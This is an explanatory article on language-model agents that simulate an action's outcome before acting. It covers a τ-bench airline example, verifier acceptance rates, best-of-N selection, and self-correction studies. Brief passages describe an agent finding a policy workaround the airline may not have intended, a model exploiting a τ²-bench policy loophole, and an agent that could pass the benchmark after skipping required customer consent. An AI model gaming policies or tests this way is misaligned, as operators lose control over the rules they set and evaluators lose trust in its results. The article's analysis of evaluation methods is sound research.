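# Language models that check their own actions by simulating the outcome

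## What it means to check an action by simulating it

A language model is a neural network that produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it turns some of that text into actions, such as a call to a booking system, a command in a terminal or a click on a web page. An agent can carry out the first action it comes up with, or it can first predict what the world would look like after that action and go ahead only if the prediction looks right. A simulator is anything that predicts the state an environment will be in after an action. Engineers have long built simulators for robots and game-playing programs, and call them world models.

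For language models the predicted state is usually text. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of such simulators, write the prediction as

ŝₜ₊₁ = M(sₜ, aₜ)

where sₜ is the state the agent can see now, aₜ is the candidate action, M is the simulator and ŝₜ₊₁ is its prediction of the next state. The prediction might be a web page, the output of a terminal or the reply of a booking system.

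### One flight, three candidates

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in a small imaginary airline with 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and a written policy. The agent can read and change the airline's database only through tools. Under the policy, passengers on basic economy tickets may not change flights, but any passenger may cancel within 24 hours of booking. The booking software enforces neither rule, so the agent has to apply them itself before it calls a tool.

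Suppose a customer bought a basic economy ticket this morning and now wants to travel a day later. The agent proposes three candidates:

- move the existing reservation to the later flight;
- book the later flight and leave the old reservation alone;
- cancel the old reservation, then book the later flight.

Next, the model predicts the state of the database after each candidate action. Moving the reservation would put the customer on the right plane but would breach the policy. Booking the new flight without cancelling the old one would leave the customer with two tickets and two charges. Cancelling and rebooking would leave one valid ticket, with a refund for the old one due in five to seven business days. This last prediction takes two steps, and the second starts from the predicted result of the first, which makes the chain a rollout. *R-WoM* (2025), which concerns agents that operate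 computers, describes the general case, in which the model looks k steps ahead for each of m candidates.

The agent then judges each simulated outcome against the goal, which is to get the customer onto the later flight within the airline's rules and, presumably, without the customer paying twice. Only the third candidate passes. The policy also requires the customer's explicit consent before any change to a booking, so the agent asks for it before acting.

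Suppose instead that the customer bought the ticket a week ago, without travel insurance. Cancelling would then break the policy too, so the agent rejects every candidate. It can revise, using the reasons for the rejections to propose something new. For example, it might upgrade the ticket to economy, which the policy allows even for basic economy passengers, and then change the flight. The airline may not have intended to allow this workaround. Or the agent can refuse, which means carrying out none of the candidates and telling the customer so.

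Some agents run only part of the loop. In some of the systems that Li and colleagues survey, the check only passes or blocks a single action. Others rank several candidates, and a few send weak ones back for rewriting. Best-of-N selection samples N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. It always selects a candidate, even when all of them are bad, so *World Modelling Improves Language Model Agents* (Guo, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2025) adds a minimum score below which the model refuses.

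### Why the agent cannot simply try everything

Trying every candidate is often the best policy for a mathematical answer, or for a program in a sealed test environment, because a wrong attempt only uses a little computing time. But Guo and colleagues point out that nobody wants an agent to make k payments so that one of them is correct, or to book k tickets on the same flight. The fictional shop in τ-bench allows only one exchange per delivered order, so an agent that leaves an item out of the call cannot try again.

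*Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists further obstacles. A web agent may submit, delete or send something by mistake. It gets feedback from the real environment only after it acts, and live services are hard to copy, so it cannot easily run twenty attempts in parallel. One attempt can also take hours when the candidate action is to train a machine-learning model, as in some of the systems that Li and colleagues describe.

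Some real actions carry almost none of this risk. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, divide tool calls into reads, which leave the state unchanged, and calls that change it. The agent can recover from a mistaken read by deleting the result from its history, but editing the history can't restore a record it has overwritten. A read used to check a candidate is a read-only probe. In the flight example, the agent can use a probe to look up the fare class and time of purchase instead of assuming them.

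A probe cannot show the result of an action that nobody has taken yet. To predict that result, the agent needs a simulator, but *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* warns that a confidently wrong simulator can be worse than none.

### Where the check can fail

Checking the flight change depends on a belief about the current situation, a prediction of what the change would do, and a judgment of the result. Any one of these can be wrong while the other two are right.

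Suppose the agent wrongly assumes that the ticket is ordinary economy. It will then break the rule even if it knows the policy and exactly what the change tool does. *StateMirror* (2026), which deals with coding agents, defines this fault formally. An action a presupposes certain facts about the state s, for instance that a package is available or that the agent is in a particular directory. H(a, s) is the set of presupposed facts that are false in s, and the action is faulty whenever that set is not empty.

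Old notes are one source of such false beliefs. In an example from *StateWise* (2026), a coding agent's memory lists a protected branch of a code repository as unprotected, and the agent tries to force its changes onto the branch. Blocking that attempt does not correct the memory, so the agent can make the same mistake in its next task.

A simulator can also represent the current state correctly but mispredict how an action will change it. For example, an agent might predict that the airline's software will reject a flight change on a basic economy ticket, when the software would actually accept it. This error can still lead to the right verdict, which is not to attempt the change, so counting right verdicts would not reveal it. The error does damage later, when the agent reasons that trying the change is harmless because the software will reject it.

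A subtler version of the same failure can occur when an action changes something the agent doesn't see afterwards. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which can change the state without producing any informative output. A simulator could predict the visible reply word for word and still miss the deletion. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for flight bookings. An agent may say it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

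The judgment can also be wrong. If the simulator correctly predicts two tickets and two charges, a careless judge may still accept the action because the later flight is in the list. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) describes a system in which ordinary code predicts the consequences of each option and a model called Jev only evaluates them. An engineer can then look at the predicted state and see whether the prediction or the evaluation failed. This is much harder when a single model does both in one stretch of text.

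Li and colleagues note that a judge may reject a correct action because it is working from a wrongly predicted state. A bad rejection is therefore not proof of a bad judge. A good check also does not guarantee a good action, because the agent may not follow it. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore separately measure an agent's beliefs about the state, the values it attaches to actions and the actions it prefers.

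### What does the checking

In the check that needs the least compute, a model reads the problem and a candidate solution and answers "correct" or "incorrect" without simulating anything. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines such a verifier as a function V(x, y) that returns 1 or 0 for a problem x and a proposed solution y. This kind of check is not always clearly separate from simulation, because the paper's verifiers write out some reasoning before the verdict, and that reasoning could include a prediction of what would happen. Self-verification is when a model judges its own candidate, with or without a simulation.

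In internal simulation, the model that proposed an action also predicts its result. Once the agent has acted, one can compare the predicted state with the real one, which a bare verdict does not allow. The weakness is that the same gaps in the model's knowledge affect both the proposal and the prediction. If it proposed moving the basic economy ticket because it did not know the rule, asking it to predict the result is unlikely to teach it the rule. The model may also show own-error dependence, a tendency to accept its own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers.

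A separately trained simulator might not share those gaps. One simulator can also serve many agents, and its developers can improve it without changing the agents. But Li and colleagues point out that the agent has to accept states in exactly the form the simulator produces, and that a mismatch in vocabulary or level of detail can degrade the results without any visible error. A single model that both acts and simulates avoids the mismatch, but the two skills compete for the same capacity. Where the rules are fixed enough to write down, as in a board game, the simulator can be ordinary code, which a person can read and which gives the same prediction every time.

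All of these checkers can be wrong about whether an action works. An oracle is whatever determines the right answer, either the real environment or an exact checker such as a rules engine or a full test suite. The term comes from software testing. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function that accepts or rejects the behaviours it covers and gives no answer for the rest. They compare it with an ideal "ground truth" oracle, which always gives the right answer but is unavailable except in trivial cases. A test oracle is sound if it accepts only correct behaviours, and complete if it accepts all of them.

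The oracles people use in practice often err in both directions. A small test suite can let faulty code through because a finite set of inputs cannot certify behaviour on other inputs (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, *SWE-Proof*, 2026). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that tests can also reject valid solutions when they follow one reference solution too closely.

The airline test can pass a bad action and fail a good one. τ-bench compares the final database with the expected one, and Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could match it after skipping the customer's confirmation. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench, a successor to the test, by finding a loophole in the policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. Replacing tests with mathematical proof reduces the problem but doesn't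 remove it. Ma and colleagues verify code against a formal specification, but no proof can show that the specification matches what people meant in words.

### How to measure a check

Suppose 60 of 100 candidate actions would work and 40 would not. A check accepts 54 of the good actions and 10 of the bad ones.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The check lets a candidate through | It accepts 64 of the 100 |
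| Refusal | The agent carries out nothing, because no candidate passes | Every way of changing the ticket breaks the policy, so the agent says no |
| True acceptance rate (t) | Share of correct candidates that the check accepts | 54 / 60 = 90% |
| False acceptance rate (f) | Share of wrong candidates that the check accepts | 10 / 40 = 25% |
| Precision | Share of accepted candidates that are correct | 54 / 64 ≈ 84% |
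| pass@k | Chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds | At 75% per attempt, pass@3 = 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98% |
| pass^k | Chance that all k attempts succeed | At 75% per attempt, pass^3 = 0.75³ ≈ 42% |

A sound oracle has f = 0 and a complete one has t = 100%. A false acceptance lets the agent take a wrong action, while a false rejection discards a good candidate, so the agent has to propose again or refuse. Precision is closest to what a customer would call reliability, but it depends on the share of candidates that were good to begin with. The improvement is the difference between precision and that share (here 84 − 60 = 24 points). Precision also needs to be read alongside the refusal rate, because an agent that acts correctly for one customer in a hundred and refuses the rest has a precision of 100% but doesn't help the other ninety-nine.

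Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent has to get the same request right every time. For a task with c successes in n trials, they estimate the two measures as

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. With 6 successes in 8 trials, pass^2 is 15/28, or about 54%, and pass@2 is 27/28, or about 96%. Both figures are then averages over tasks, and this matters more than it may seem. Take one agent that always succeeds on half its tasks and never on the others, and a second agent that succeeds half the time on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 50%. The first has a pass^3 of 50% and the second only 12.5%, while their pass@3 figures are 50% and 87.5%.

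Only the second agent could benefit from a good check. On each task, it will probably propose at least one right action in three attempts. But if the action is a booking, it can carry out only one of the three, so it needs a way to tell which one to choose.

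## What a fallible check can add, in theory

How much a check helps with that choice depends on three numbers: the chance p that a candidate is correct, and the check's two acceptance rates, t for correct candidates and f for wrong ones. Out of many candidates, a share pt is correct and gets accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and gets accepted anyway. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

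precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule, and it is easier to use with odds. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so a 70% chance means odds of 7 to 3. Dividing the first share by the second gives

odds after acceptance = odds before × t/f

Acceptance by the check multiplies the odds that an action is good by t/f, so the check's contribution depends only on that ratio. Suppose 70% of candidate actions are good (p = 0.7) and the check accepts 90% of those (t = 0.9). If it also accepts 30% of bad actions (f = 0.3), acceptance triples the odds from 7 to 3 to 7 to 1, and precision, the share of accepted actions that are good, is 87.5%. If f is 0.71, acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.27, and precision is about 75%. The two checks treat good actions identically, so observing only those actions wouldn't reveal the difference. When t equals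 f, as with a check that accepts everything, acceptance leaves the odds unchanged.

A rate like 0.71 can easily arise when a model checks its own work. Suppose two thirds of the wrong candidates come from a false belief that the simulation shares, so these candidates look as good as correct ones and pass 90% of the time. If the remaining third pass 30% of the time, f is 0.7 overall.

The starting odds matter as much as the check. On a hard problem with p = 0.1, the better of the two checks raises the odds that an accepted action is right from 1:9 to 1:3, so three quarters of the accepted actions are still wrong.

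### Sampling until something passes

An agent whose candidate fails the check can propose another, and keep going until one passes. Write s for the chance that any one candidate gets accepted, pt + (1 − p)f. If the attempts are independent, the first accepted candidate is correct with probability pt/s, whether it was the first attempt or the fiftieth. With at most N attempts,

chance of carrying out a correct action = (pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

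Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this formula and extends it to candidates from several models. The second factor approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the precision from before, and N does not appear in it. For p = 0.7, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 the results are:

| Attempts allowed | Right action | Wrong action | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with no check | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| 1 | 63% | 9% | 28% |
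| 2 | 80.6% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| 3 | 85.6% | 12.2% | 2.2% |
| No limit | 87.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

In every row with a check, seven out of eight actions carried out are correct. Extra attempts turn refusals into actions, but the new actions are wrong as often as the old ones. An oracle would do much better with the same candidates, because three attempts contain at least one correct action 97.3% of the time.

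Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) made this argument in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, when many people hoped a weak model could match a strong one by writing programs until one passed the tests. They used HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, with its ordinary tests as the check and a much larger test suite as the oracle. Even with unlimited attempts, some of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model. Those models are long out of date, but the ceiling follows from arithmetic and applies to any check with f above zero.

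Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worth making when mistakes are penalized. A correct program earned one point, an accepted wrong one lost between zero and eight, and finding no passing program scored zero. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often under ten. With a four-point penalty for a wrong program, it was at most five for all four models they plotted. The Code Llama and Command models were an exception. Their false acceptances rose more slowly with the number of attempts, so the best number was much higher, especially when the penalty was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

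There is a best number of attempts because precision is constant only on a single problem. Across many problems, it falls with each attempt, since the easy ones pass early and the hard ones remain. In their simplified model, 58% of tasks are easy, with p = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with p = 0.13, while t = 1 and f = 0.25. These figures imply that programs accepted on the first attempt are correct 84% of the time, on the second 58%, and on the third 42%. If accepting a wrong program does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, the agent should stop after two attempts.

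The value of f also depends on the model proposing the actions, so a check needs new measurements whenever that model changes. Iyengar compared 17 models on the same programming tests and found that f rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early and weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models' wrong programs are harder to catch. This is compatible with the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that a passing program from a weak model is more likely to be wrong. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests never reject a correct program. With the values of f above, precision is 88% for the weak model and 97% for the strong one.

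A check can also be too narrow. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read solutions that an automatic check had passed because the final answer was right. Some of the solutions reached that answer through faulty reasoning. This happened with every model and sampling method they tried, and sampling more solutions did not eliminate the problem.

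### Picking the highest score

For best-of-N selection the theory needs a different quantity: ρ (rho), the correlation between a candidate's score and its true quality.

Put both on a standard scale, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and assume that together they follow a normal distribution. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, split the true quality G of a candidate into a part that follows its score P and a part unrelated to it:

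G = ρP + √(1 − ρ²) Z

Z is random and independent of the scores. Best-of-N selection looks only at P, so it has no tendency to pick a high or low Z, and the Z of the winner averages zero. That leaves

expected true quality of the winner = ρ × E[max of N]

where E[max of N] is the average of the highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner's score averages E[max of N] itself. Anyone who takes the score at face value therefore overestimates the winner by (1 − ρ) × E[max of N], and the overestimate grows with N.

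*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) gives E[max of N] as about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. With ρ = 0.5, the top-scoring candidate is actually 0.51 standard deviations above average in a pool of four and 0.88 in a pool of sixteen, and its score overestimates it by the same amounts. Selecting from sixteen is still better than selecting from four, even though the winning score is more inflated. The inflation matters when best-of-N selection also requires a minimum score, as in Guo and colleagues' method, because a larger pool makes it more likely that an ordinary candidate will reach the minimum by luck.

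An unreliable score also wastes computation. With ρ = 0.5, an agent needs about 31 candidates to do as well as it would with four candidates and a perfect score. Reddy M and Karmakar give a simpler rule, N^(1/ρ²), which yields 256 candidates in this case, but they warn that it holds only for very large N and greatly overstates the number needed for small pools.

Statisticians call this overestimate the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse. Hu and Tang studied it in language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep whichever version scores best on a small set of test questions. With sixteen questions, the winner's real advantage over the other versions was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. They also show that the overestimate occurs even when there is only one change to consider. For example, a change might make things worse by one unit,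 and its measurement might be right on average with a typical error of one unit. If the system adopts the change only when the measurement is positive, the measurements that lead to adoption overestimate the change's effect by 1.53 units on average. So even an unbiased simulator gives biased predictions for the actions that an agent goes on to take.

The normal assumption is convenient, and it fails in ways that can make selection actively harmful. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give correct and wrong answers separate normal distributions of scores. Suppose correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Among a few candidates the higher average usually wins. In a large pool, though, the highest score of all probably belongs to a wrong answer, and accuracy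 falls towards zero as N grows. They estimate the crossover at

N* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²))

where μ is the average score, σ the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. If the averages differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, N* is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by only 0.25, it is nearly 3,000. The formula gives only a rough scale, but it shows how sensitive the outcome is to a small difference in spread. A simulator might well produce such a difference, since a few wrong actions will happen to exploit whatever it gets most wrong.

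Choosing the option with the highest predicted payoff can fail even without random noise. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a noiseless example in which a predictive model of the wrong shape looks accurate overall. The option it ranks first has a predicted payoff comparable to the best available payoff, but its true payoff is zero. Choosing the highest prediction selects an option in the region where the model is wrong.

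Reddy M and Karmakar measured how far actual results differed from their formula's predictions. In a test where the candidates were small programs, a learned score with ρ of about 0.50 delivered only 0.32 of the gain from a perfect score at N = 4,096. Language-model judges did better than the formula predicts. With ρ of about 0.12, they delivered 0.74 of the perfect gain at N = 32, because they identified the top candidates well even though their scores tracked quality poorly elsewhere. Using rank correlation instead of ordinary correlation cut the typical prediction error for those judges to about 4%. So ρ is reasonable for choosing the better of two checks, but it doesn't reliably predict how much either will help.

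### Can a model learn anything from itself?

All of this assumes that the check carries some information about whether the candidate is right. There is a general argument that internal simulation can't add any, because the model's prediction comes from the same weights and the same prompt as its proposal.

A theorem called the data processing inequality makes the argument precise. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If X is a fact about the world, D is everything the model has to go on and Y is anything it computes from D, then

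I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; D)

Random sampling does not help, because its randomness is independent of X. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) applies the theorem to models that train on their own output, and concludes that each round can only preserve or lose information about the target. Outside data or a check against the truth removes this limit.

Simulation cannot answer some questions. If neither the prompt nor the model's memory contains the time the customer bought the ticket, the agent has to look it up.

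But the inequality compares Y with the best possible use of D, and a model's first answer rarely achieves that. If the prompt includes the purchase time and the rule about cancelling within 24 hours, it implies that the customer may cancel and rebook. A model that answers at once may overlook this and find it only by following the steps through. Its answer then improves, although it has learned no new fact about the airline. Even *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which is sceptical of self-improvement, accepts that computation can improve access to what the inputs already contain, though it cannot create information about an outside mechanism.

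Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that classical information theory misses this because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would know every consequence of the rules of chess on reading them. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that was given only the rules and reached superhuman play by playing against itself. By classical measures, it learned almost nothing. They propose a measure called epiplexity, the amount of structure that an observer with limited computation can extract from data, which can increase through computation alone. An earlier measure, predictive V-information, can also increase this way, according to *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026).

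AlphaZero is encouraging but a special case, because its rules were exact. A model that simulates an airline from memory may have some of the rules wrong, and careful reasoning from a wrong rule can make a wrong conclusion look better supported. The argument against self-checking therefore holds for errors caused by missing or false facts, but not in general, because a simulation can help with errors caused by not thinking the consequences through.

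### When checking is easier than producing

To improve on its first answer, a model needs to be better at judging candidate answers than at producing them. Researchers call this difference the generation-verification gap. In *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025) treat this gap as the cause of a model's improvement from training on its own data, and use it to estimate where that improvement will stop.

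Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, distinguish three kinds of gap. The computational kind occurs in puzzles such as sudoku, where filling in a hard grid takes a long search but checking a finished one takes a minute. The factual kind is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. In the aesthetic kind, someone can prefer good writing without being able to produce it.

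Checking an action by simulation mixes the first two. A proposed action narrows the work, since the model has to predict one outcome instead of searching through everything it might do. But a proposed booking, unlike a finished sudoku, can't be checked from its contents alone, because the checker also has to know how the booking system will respond. If the rules are in front of the model, there is good reason to expect a gap, and it is mostly computational. If the model has to remember them, the check depends on the factual gap.

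Davidson and colleagues studied that gap by training eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could produce it. The gap usually closed as training continued, though one small model kept it throughout. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to produce the answers collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly. Checking therefore has an advantage only when a model has had enough exposure to a fact to recognise it but not enough to produce it.

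The same pattern appeared in commercial models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right 50% of the time. When shown scores, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. In the notation used here, p = 0.5, t = 0.80 and f = 0.12, which gives a precision of 87%.

That figure is probably too optimistic for self-checking, because the researchers, not the model, supplied the false scores. A model's own wrong answer is one it already found plausible. Another of their tests supports this. They asked models whether a certain song held a certain place in the weekly music charts. The models were better at rejecting a random song from the top ten than one that had held that place a week earlier or later.

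Outdated facts cause a related problem. When the researchers changed an invented fact and trained the models on the new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. An agent with this fault could state an airline's new cancellation rule correctly and still approve an action that only the old rule allowed. More reasoning did not close the gap in the commercial models. It made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, which raises both t and f.

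Checking an answer is sometimes harder than producing one. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) tested models that choose among candidate answers to questions about videos. In one case, the model was slightly more accurate when it answered the questions itself instead of choosing a candidate.

### What has to be true for a check to help

First, the pool has to contain a correct candidate, and sampling provides one less reliably than a model's average success rate would suggest. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B, an older open model, solved problems from a mathematics benchmark 27% of the time on average. Ten attempts included a correct answer for 61% of the problems, compared with the 96% expected if all were equally hard, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. A second model often failed on the same ones.

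The figure climbed to 98% with enough attempts, but taking the most common answer got only about 43% right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) explains that voting stalls because more votes only make the most common answer more certain to win, and on some problems that answer is wrong.

Second, t has to be higher than f, with f measured on the wrong candidates the agent actually produces. A stricter threshold usually lowers both rates, so its value depends on how much f falls for each good candidate lost. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that this trade-off and the pool's coverage of good answers determine how far selection falls short of the best possible result.

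Third, the check must not share all the errors of the model that made the proposal. If every wrong candidate came from an error that the check shared, f would equal t, and acceptance would be no evidence that a candidate was right. Adding more checks helps only if they make different mistakes. In the example with p = 0.7, requiring two independent checks with t = 0.9 and f = 0.3 to both accept would raise precision from 87.5% to about 95%. Real checks are rarely so independent. Iyengar tested eight language models as judges of answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and found that at least six of the eight accepted a third of the wrong answers. Replacing one judgment with a majority of nine raised t from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised f from 50.7% to 53.4%. The ratio t/f fell slightly, so the extra judgments did not make acceptance stronger evidence. On GPQA, a set of difficult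 science questions, the majority lowered f by a quarter and raised t, and the share of questions answered correctly rose by up to 4.8 points.

Finally, wrong rejections have to cost less than the wrong actions that the check prevents. Let a right action be worth B, a wrong one cost C and a refusal count as zero. For a single candidate, the check pays for itself when

(1 − p)(1 − f)C > p(1 − t)B

The left side is the harm avoided, and the right side is the good work lost. With p = 0.7 and t = 0.9, a check with f = 0.3 is worth having if a wrong action does more than a third as much harm as a right one does good. With f = 0.71, the harm has to be more than 80% of the good. A duplicate ticket might well be that harmful, but a failed search query would not.

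When a wrong action carries no penalty, checking a single candidate can only do harm. Software benchmarks usually score this way, counting both refusals and wrong answers as failures. Iyengar found that filtering one attempt per task on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real software problems, cut the share solved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Checking becomes more useful when the model can try again, because wrongly rejecting a candidate then only means producing another. Iyengar's proposed method for setting the threshold used no check for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

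## Self-checking compared with exact checkers

Researchers cannot derive t and f from theory when a model judges its own work, but they can measure them on tasks with an exact checker, such as puzzles with known rules. They can also run the same loop with the exact checker to see how much performance is lost when the model relies on its own verdicts.

### Early results with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

By 2023 several research groups had reported that language models gave better answers after reviewing their own work. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) noticed that some of those experiments had used the answer key to decide when to stop reviewing. They compared this method, which stopped as soon as the answer matched the key, with one in which the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer. In both, the model answered a question,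 then reviewed its answer and answered again up to twice.

| Model and questions | First answer | Key stops the loop | Model decides, two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense (multiple choice) | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, questions combining several facts | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
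| GPT-4, common sense (multiple choice) | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, questions combining several facts | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

Using the answer key can only help, because the model never abandons a correct answer. On multiple-choice questions, the key also rules out a wrong option. Each common-sense question has five options, so after a wrong first answer, guessing two different options from the remaining four will find the right one half the time. Guessing alone would have raised GPT-3.5's score from 75.8% to 87.9%, which is most of the gain in the table.

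Without the key, accuracy fell in all six rows. Let p be the share of first answers that are right, b the share of right answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Then

accuracy after review = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)r

For GPT-4 on school mathematics, where p is 0.955, the review breaks even only if it corrects wrong answers at 21 times the rate at which it changes right answers to wrong ones. GPT-3.5 fell far short of that ratio on the same problems. It usually kept its first answer, and when it changed one, it turned right answers into wrong ones more often than the reverse.

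The wording of the request affected the results. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, its accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one question in 200. With the same request, the accuracy of Llama-2, an open model, dropped from 62.0% to 41.5%. So for the better models, the experiment is stronger evidence that self-checking did not help than that it did harm.

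Huang and colleagues also attributed one earlier success of self-review, on a writing task, to a review prompt that spelled out requirements the original prompt had left vague. When they put those requirements in the original prompt, a single attempt scored 81.8, and reviewing lowered the score to 75.1.

### Puzzles with a perfect checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) tested GPT-4 on four kinds of puzzle, with 100 examples of each. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours points so that any two joined by a line have different colours. In Blocksworld, the player plans how to rearrange stacked blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with its actions and facts renamed; one action, for example, is called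 "succumb".

GPT-4 proposed a solution, a critic judged it, and GPT-4 tried again if the critic rejected it, for up to 15 rounds. The critic was either GPT-4 itself or ordinary software that is always right. In a third version, GPT-4 got no feedback and answered the original question repeatedly until the software accepted an answer, up to 15 times.

| Puzzle | One attempt | GPT-4 as critic | Exact checker, yes/no feedback | Exact checker, no feedback | Wrong answers GPT-4 accepted | Right answers GPT-4 rejected |
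|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% | 10.4% | 20.7% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% | 6.5% | 95.8% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% | 18.6% | 15.5% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% | 0.5% | 97.1% |

False rejections account for the collapse in graph colouring. GPT-4 accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings, so it discarded nearly all its correct answers and moved on to worse ones. It accepted wrong colourings at a slightly higher rate, 25 of 382, so the colourings it accepted were, if anything, less likely to be correct than those it rejected.

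Self-checking failed on the Game of 24 for a different reason. GPT-4 was a fairly good judge, with t/f of about 7.6, but almost all its proposals were wrong, and it had a 10.4% chance of accepting each wrong one. Over 15 independent rounds, the chance of accepting at least one wrong answer rises to about 81%, so the loop would usually stop at a wrong answer before it reached a right one. GPT-4's critiques were also often mistaken, and each one became part of the next prompt.

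Blocksworld is the puzzle most like an agent's work, because checking a plan means simulating it. The checker follows the actions one by one, tests whether each is possible in the state left by the earlier ones, and compares the final state with the goal. Blocksworld was the only puzzle on which GPT-4's self-check helped. Renaming the actions does not change how the puzzle works, so a faithful simulation would give the same verdicts. But GPT-4's false rejections rose from 15.5% to 97.1% when the actions were renamed. Its check evidently depended on familiar words at least as much as on the rules it was given.

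GPT-4 sometimes calculated the right value and still rejected the answer. When Stechly and colleagues gave it only expressions that equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that detailed feedback adds little, because asking again until the exact checker accepts an answer does about as well. That holds for three of the puzzles, but in Blocksworld, pointing out the first faulty action raised the success rate from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for asking again without feedback. For plans, knowing which step fails seems to help a lot, provided the information is true.

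### Leading models grade their own proofs

In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested much stronger models than the outdated 2023 version of GPT-4, on harder material. They gave 80 recent olympiad-level problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. Ordinary software cannot check proofs written in prose, so mathematicians served as the oracle. The mathematicians spent more than 500 hours judging each of the 1,860 steps in 200 of the resulting solutions, and marked 58% of the steps correct. They counted a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake or made a claim without enough justification.

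The models then judged the same steps. We can calculate their acceptance rates for correct and wrong steps from averages that Pandit and colleagues report. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted about 88% of correct steps and 21% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds that a step was correct by about four. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 97% of correct steps but also 56% of wrong ones, so its acceptance multiplied the odds by only 1.7. The weakest of the 29 models in the study marked nearly every step correct. GPT-4 did the opposite in graph colouring, so one cannot assume in advance whether a poor checker will accept too much or reject too much.

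On most problems, the share of steps that a model judged correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. A judge that accepts every step agrees with the mathematicians only on the correct ones, so its score equals the share written correctly. To score higher, a model has to reject more wrong steps than correct ones. The strict marking may have made this easier, since one early mistake can make all the later steps wrong.

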